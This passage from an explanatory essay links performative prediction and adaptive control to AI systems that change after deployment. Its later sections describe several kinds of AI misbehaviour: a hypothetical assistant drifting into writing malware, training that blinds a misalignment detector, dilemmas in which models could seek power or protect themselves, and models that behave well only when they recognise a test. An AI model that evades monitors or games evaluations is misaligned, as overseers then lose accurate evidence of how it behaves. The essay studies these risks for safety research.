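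Feedback can change which design an engineer should choose. In the flood wall example, adding a future with extreme change made the high wall the minimax regret choice, because it cost 60 in that future and the raisable wall cost 90. If the high wall also attracts new houses that add 70 to its cost in the extreme future, and the other walls attract none, it costs 130 there. Its largest regret is then 40, compared with 4 for the raisable wall, so the raisable wall is the minimax regret choice again. The town could learn this only by simulating how people would respond to each wall.

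### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A prediction can also influence the outcome it is meant to predict, in which case computer scientists call it performative. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model estimates that a borrower is likely to default. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely.

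*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea that forecasts can change outcomes to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that this effect made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, and both stay within fixed limits, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

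Developers usually respond to a changed environment by retraining the model on new data, which may or may not make its forecasts accurate. Suppose a traffic service predicts the delay on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the predicted delay is long. Each day the service publishes the previous day's actual delay as its new forecast. If drivers react mildly, the delay in minutes is 30 − 0.5 × forecast. If they react strongly, it is 50 − 1.5 × forecast. In both cases a forecast of 20 minutes would be exactly right, and the service's first forecast is 22.

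| Day | Forecast, mild reaction | Actual delay | Forecast, strong reaction | Actual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 19 | 22 | 17 |
| 2 | 19 | 20.5 | 17 | 24.5 |
| 3 | 20.5 | 19.8 | 24.5 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 20.1 | 13.3 | 30.1 |

With a mild reaction, the distance from 20 halves every day. With a strong reaction, it grows by half every day, so retraining makes the forecasts worse.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let ε measure how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply the model's error curves upwards around its best setting, and β how sensitive training is to a change in the data. Repeated retraining settles down if

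ε < γ/β,

and each round then leaves at most εβ/γ of the previous distance from the stable model. In the traffic example γ/β is 1, and ε is 0.5 or 1.5. The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same response, which may not be true of people who learn from experience.

A stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, but it isn't necessarily a good one, because a different model might produce better data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, in which nothing people hear challenges their beliefs. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions can match the true probabilities perfectly and still explain none of the differences between outcomes. For instance, if telling every pupil that they have a 50% chance of passing an exam led exactly half of them to pass at random, the forecast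 would be correct but useless.

### When users adapt to an AI system

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers optimise a model, deploying it causes a distribution shift, and they optimise again. People may respond deliberately, as when loan applicants change whatever information the bank's model uses. The shift can also come from many systems at once. Cheng and colleagues list the collective behaviour of interacting agents among the reasons conditions in use differ from past data.

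The mailbox agent could change its own environment in this way. It wrongly deletes messages in half of the tasks where the customer's archive is full. Suppose that before launch 0.01% of tasks involve a full archive, so the agent fails once in 20,000 tasks, which is half the company's limit. Customers who trust the agent may stop clearing out their archives. If the share of full archives triples, the agent will fail three times in 20,000 tasks and exceed the limit. The company could not have predicted this from the records of people who had never used the agent, because those people still cleared out their own archives.

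An agent's success can also bring in different users and harder work. People who see it handle simple requests may give it more complicated ones and check its answers less often. As with a levee, fewer small failures could then leave people less prepared for a large one. This is an inference from the levee effect, not an experimental result. A developer could test it by tracking how often users review the agent's work.

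Feedback also creates a new way for a proxy goal to look like the intended one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a platform can improve its predictions by learning what people like or by steering them towards more predictable things. Suppose developers train a recommendation system on old viewing records. The system can't change what those viewers watched, so training on the records can't distinguish "find what people like" from "make people like what was recommended". The two goals lead to different behaviour only after deployment, when the system can influence its viewers.

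### Controllers that adjust themselves

Engineers have about 70 years of experience with machines that change their own settings. A controller, such as a thermostat, is a device or program that measures how far something is from its target and corrects the difference. The strength of the correction is fixed in an ordinary controller, but an adaptive controller monitors its own performance and adjusts settings like this one while it runs.

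Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, explain that aircraft designers wanted adaptive controllers because fast aircraft fly in such varied conditions that fixed settings might suit only some of them. In 1958, researchers proposed what became known as the MIT rule,

rate of change of a setting = −k × e × (change in e per unit change in the setting),

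where e is the difference between the aircraft's actual response and the desired one, and k sets the speed of adaptation. The rule moves each setting in the direction that reduces the error, which is also how software trains a neural network.

The MIT rule could become unstable, especially if the lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting was long enough. In the following two decades, engineers developed adaptive controllers with mathematical proofs of stability. But the proofs assumed that the designer's model had the right form and only its parameter values were unknown. In 1982, Rohrs and colleagues showed that these controllers could also fail if the real system had dynamics missing from the model or faced even limited disturbances.

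A room heater shows how this can happen. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room is too cold. Every minute the controller adds enough heat to warm the room by k × x degrees, while a draught cools it by 0.2 degrees. According to the designers' model,

x next minute = x now − k × x now + 0.2,

so the room settles at 0.2/k degrees below the target. With k at 0.5 it is 0.4 degrees too cold, and with k at 0.8 only 0.25. The adaptive program therefore raises k as long as an error remains. The model is stable for any k below 2, so the designers allow k to rise as far as 1.5.

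The real heater takes an extra minute to respond, which the model omits. The correction then depends on the previous minute's temperature:

x next minute = x now − k × x one minute ago + 0.2.

This system is stable only if k is below 1. Above that, each correction arrives too late and pushes the temperature too far the other way. When k is 1.2, the swings grow by about 10% a minute. As k rises slowly towards 1, the room's average temperature gets steadily closer to the target, so someone who watched only that average would think the adaptation was working.

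### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was a US rocket plane that flew at more than five times the speed of sound. On November 15, 1967, the only one with an adaptive control system broke up in flight and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams.

According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the accident began with an electrical fault in an onboard experiment, which affected the guidance and control systems. The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017) describes what followed. The plane drifted off its heading and went into a spin. Adams recovered from the spin, but the plane was now upside down in a dive at 4.7 times the speed of sound. As the plane reached thicker air, the adaptive system made the nose swing up and down more and more violently until the forces tore the plane apart.

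The controller was one of several causes. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also examined failures in the electrical power and instruments, and found that they had substantially affected the pilot's decisions. The same type of controller had worked well on earlier flights. The crash therefore shows that an adaptive system can pass many ordinary tests and still fail in a rare combination of conditions, but it is poor evidence that adaptation is always dangerous.

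In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the controller's behaviour in a detailed simulation and designed a replacement with a mathematical proof of correctness. NASA also used concepts from the X-15 in an adaptive system for its Space Launch System rocket.

### How engineers limit adaptation

The simplest remedy is to keep the adjustable settings within fixed limits. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that this keeps a simple adaptive system from running out of control for a certain class of unmodelled dynamics, and demonstrates it on the example that Rohrs and colleagues used. In the heater example, limiting k to 0.8 would keep the system stable but leave the room 0.25 degrees too cold. The designers can choose a safe limit only if they have some idea of how long the unmodelled delay might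 be.

Engineers can also change the adaptation rule, for example by pausing adaptation when the error is no larger than the usual noise. The heater would then no longer raise k in response to a small draught. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such changes to regularization in machine learning, which limits how closely a model fits its training data.

Another group of remedies relies on varied inputs, because a controller can perform perfectly with the wrong settings. Suppose the correct output is 3a + b, where a and b are two signals, and the controller has learned a + 3b. Its error is

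e = (a + 3b) − (3a + b) = 2(b − a),

which is zero whenever a and b are equal. If they are equal in all the data, the controller has no error to correct. If a is later 1 and b is 0, the output is wrong by 2. Engineers avoid this by making sure the inputs vary enough to separate the effects of a and b, a condition called persistent excitation.

This closely resembles the problem in CoinRun, where moving the coin in some levels had the same purpose as varying a and b separately. The comparison is limited because a control engineer usually has a list of the signals that matter, while an AI developer may not know which features of a situation the system is using.

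Varying the inputs can also disrupt control. In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that a good controller must probe an uncertain system to learn about it, but also be cautious enough to keep it stable, and that too much of either interferes with the other. An airline can't put a plane full of passengers through unusual manoeuvres just to improve its controller's settings. An AI developer has the same reason to create distinguishing situations in a simulator instead of waiting for customers to encounter them.

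### AI systems that learn in use

Most developers currently train a language model, fix its weights, test it and then release it. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that people then use the same model the developers tested, but if the model keeps learning from its users, the test results are for an earlier version.

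The article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to write malicious software when evaluators test it. After release, its weights change in response to what satisfies users. Some users object to refusals, many for good reasons, such as testing their own company's security. The assistant gradually refuses less often, although nobody has attacked it or decided to change its rules. The process could also reinforce itself, since users who find that objecting works will probably object more.

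A developer can delete a harmful note from an assistant's memory, but has no reliable way to selectively remove a harmful pattern that training has spread through the weights. The same weights also store safety training and new skills, so learning one thing can damage another. Even with fixed weights, though, an agent may behave differently as its memory grows.

According to the article, the most advanced models did not yet learn from their users in this way on a large scale as of January 2026. Its example of an assistant is therefore an argument about what could happen, not evidence that it has.

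One of the article's proposals, a drift bound, resembles the control engineer's limit. The deployed model must stay within a measurable distance of the tested version, and developers must test it again if it exceeds that distance. If each day's learning changes the model's answers to 0.1% of a fixed set of questions, up to 18% of the answers could be different after 180 days. A bound of 5% would require a new test after 50 days at the earliest, or later if some changes overlap or cancel out.

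It is hard to choose what to measure, because a model might change its answers to thousands of harmless questions without becoming dangerous, or become dangerous by changing its answer to one important request. Constant testing isn't a complete solution, because a model that learns from everything it does may learn to pass the tests. The article also suggests keeping logs of what the model has learned, separating the parts that may change from those that may not, and checking whether the internal mechanisms behind its refusals are still there, but it doesn't describe any of these methods as fully developed. Medical regulators can approve planned updates in advance, but this kind of approval can't easily cover changes that depend on what users say.

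### The alignment drift hypothesis

An AI system's goals might also change through many small modifications, none of them intended to affect those goals. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025), in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, call this the alignment drift hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a system that starts out aligned, meaning that it pursues the intended goals, will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, and developers can't prevent this by selecting for good behaviour with a fixed and imperfect set of measures.

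They compare alignment to the heat in a warm pot. A warm pot in a cold room is in an unusual state, and random movements of molecules will cool it unless someone keeps supplying energy. Alignment may be a similarly specific state that random changes tend to destroy. Developers can remove the bad behaviour they detect, but systems with undetected misalignment will remain.

Clymer and colleagues point out a weakness in this argument. A system that is misaligned but passes every check is also in a very specific state, so randomness alone is no reason to expect drift towards it. The argument holds only if many more misaligned systems than aligned ones pass the checks, and if a system can go from aligned to misaligned without a noticeable drop in performance along the way. As far as they knew, nobody had tested these claims.

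They explored the idea with two simple models. The first is a population of 10,000 agents, each with its own chance of becoming misaligned at every step. Developers can detect misalignment in some agents but not in others. They replace the misaligned agents they detect with new aligned ones, which take their characteristics from the current population.

Drift turned out to be surprisingly slow, because agents that drift quickly are soon caught and replaced, which leaves those that drift slowly. After t steps, most of the remaining agents take more than about t steps to drift. If a share c/t of the population becomes permanently misaligned at step t, the total is roughly

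c × ln(t).

With c at 5%, an invented figure, about 23% of the agents would be misaligned after 100 steps, 35% after 1,000 and 46% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in time adds the same amount. The result depends heavily on the starting population. If slow-drifting agents are rare at the start, much more hidden misalignment builds up before selection has an effect.

The second model represents a single system in training with four numbers: its capability, its alignment, and the bias and noise of a misalignment detector. Training rewards capability and whatever alignment the detector reports, and occasionally pushes slightly against alignment. Each time the detector reports a problem, training improves alignment a little but also makes the detector a little less sensitive. Eventually the detector can report 100% alignment when the true figure is 50% or lower.

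This would be a serious problem for a monitoring plan, because the quantity meant to trigger action would stop changing. Flood planners don't have this problem because raising a river wall doesn't make the tide gauge less accurate. In the model, it arises because training rewards depend partly on the detector's reading, which gives developers a reason to keep some detectors out of training. The system also stayed aligned if fooling the detector reduced the system's performance enough. This could happen in a real network if the detector relied on internal signals that the network also needed to do its task.

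Clymer and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they further trained Llama-3-70B, an open language model, on ordinary instructions that neither rewarded nor discouraged good behaviour. They then tested it on dilemmas in which it could break the law to gain power or protect itself, and its behaviour hardly changed. When they did the same with GPT-4o-mini, misalignment rose and then fell, which doesn't fit steady drift. They couldn't explain the difference and called the results inconclusive.

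Other evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, reports that agents can drift from their assigned goals while they work, and in another study, training on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero's written reasoning appeared mostly benign, even though its developers had not trained it to be honest or harmless. The misalignment seen so far also looks more like models imitating characters from their training text, or repeating behaviour that training rewarded, than like models drifting into new goals.

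Clymer and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is probably false, at least for the language-model agents of November 2025. They thought it was too early to judge more powerful systems, which may learn over longer periods and hide misalignment better. But developers will also be able to use more capable AI to look for drift.

The effects of early training persisted in Brown and Young's mazes and in Kutasov and colleagues' work on Claude, which counts against the idea that any further training soon erases what came before. But the results of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* suggest that a system's history may also make it easier to change for the worse. This later evidence is indirect, because all three studies used training that researchers had planned, and none followed a system that learned from its users for months. An AI system that has benign motives at launch may not keep them throughout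 its deployment.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Even a model with fixed weights may behave differently during a test, because models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use. A good test result may then be weak evidence of how the model will behave in deployment. Clymer and colleagues expect simple behavioural tests to become less useful as models detect that the test situations are unrealistic.

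Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real situations of a certain kind. If it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, the measured rate is

(1 − 0.9) × 1% = 0.1%,

or a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would measure the 0.1% more precisely without correcting the error. An excavation crew has no such problem, because soil doesn't behave differently when someone measures it.

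A developer can make tests more realistic or check a sample of real tasks after release. Checking real tasks avoids the problem only if the model can't tell which ones people will check.
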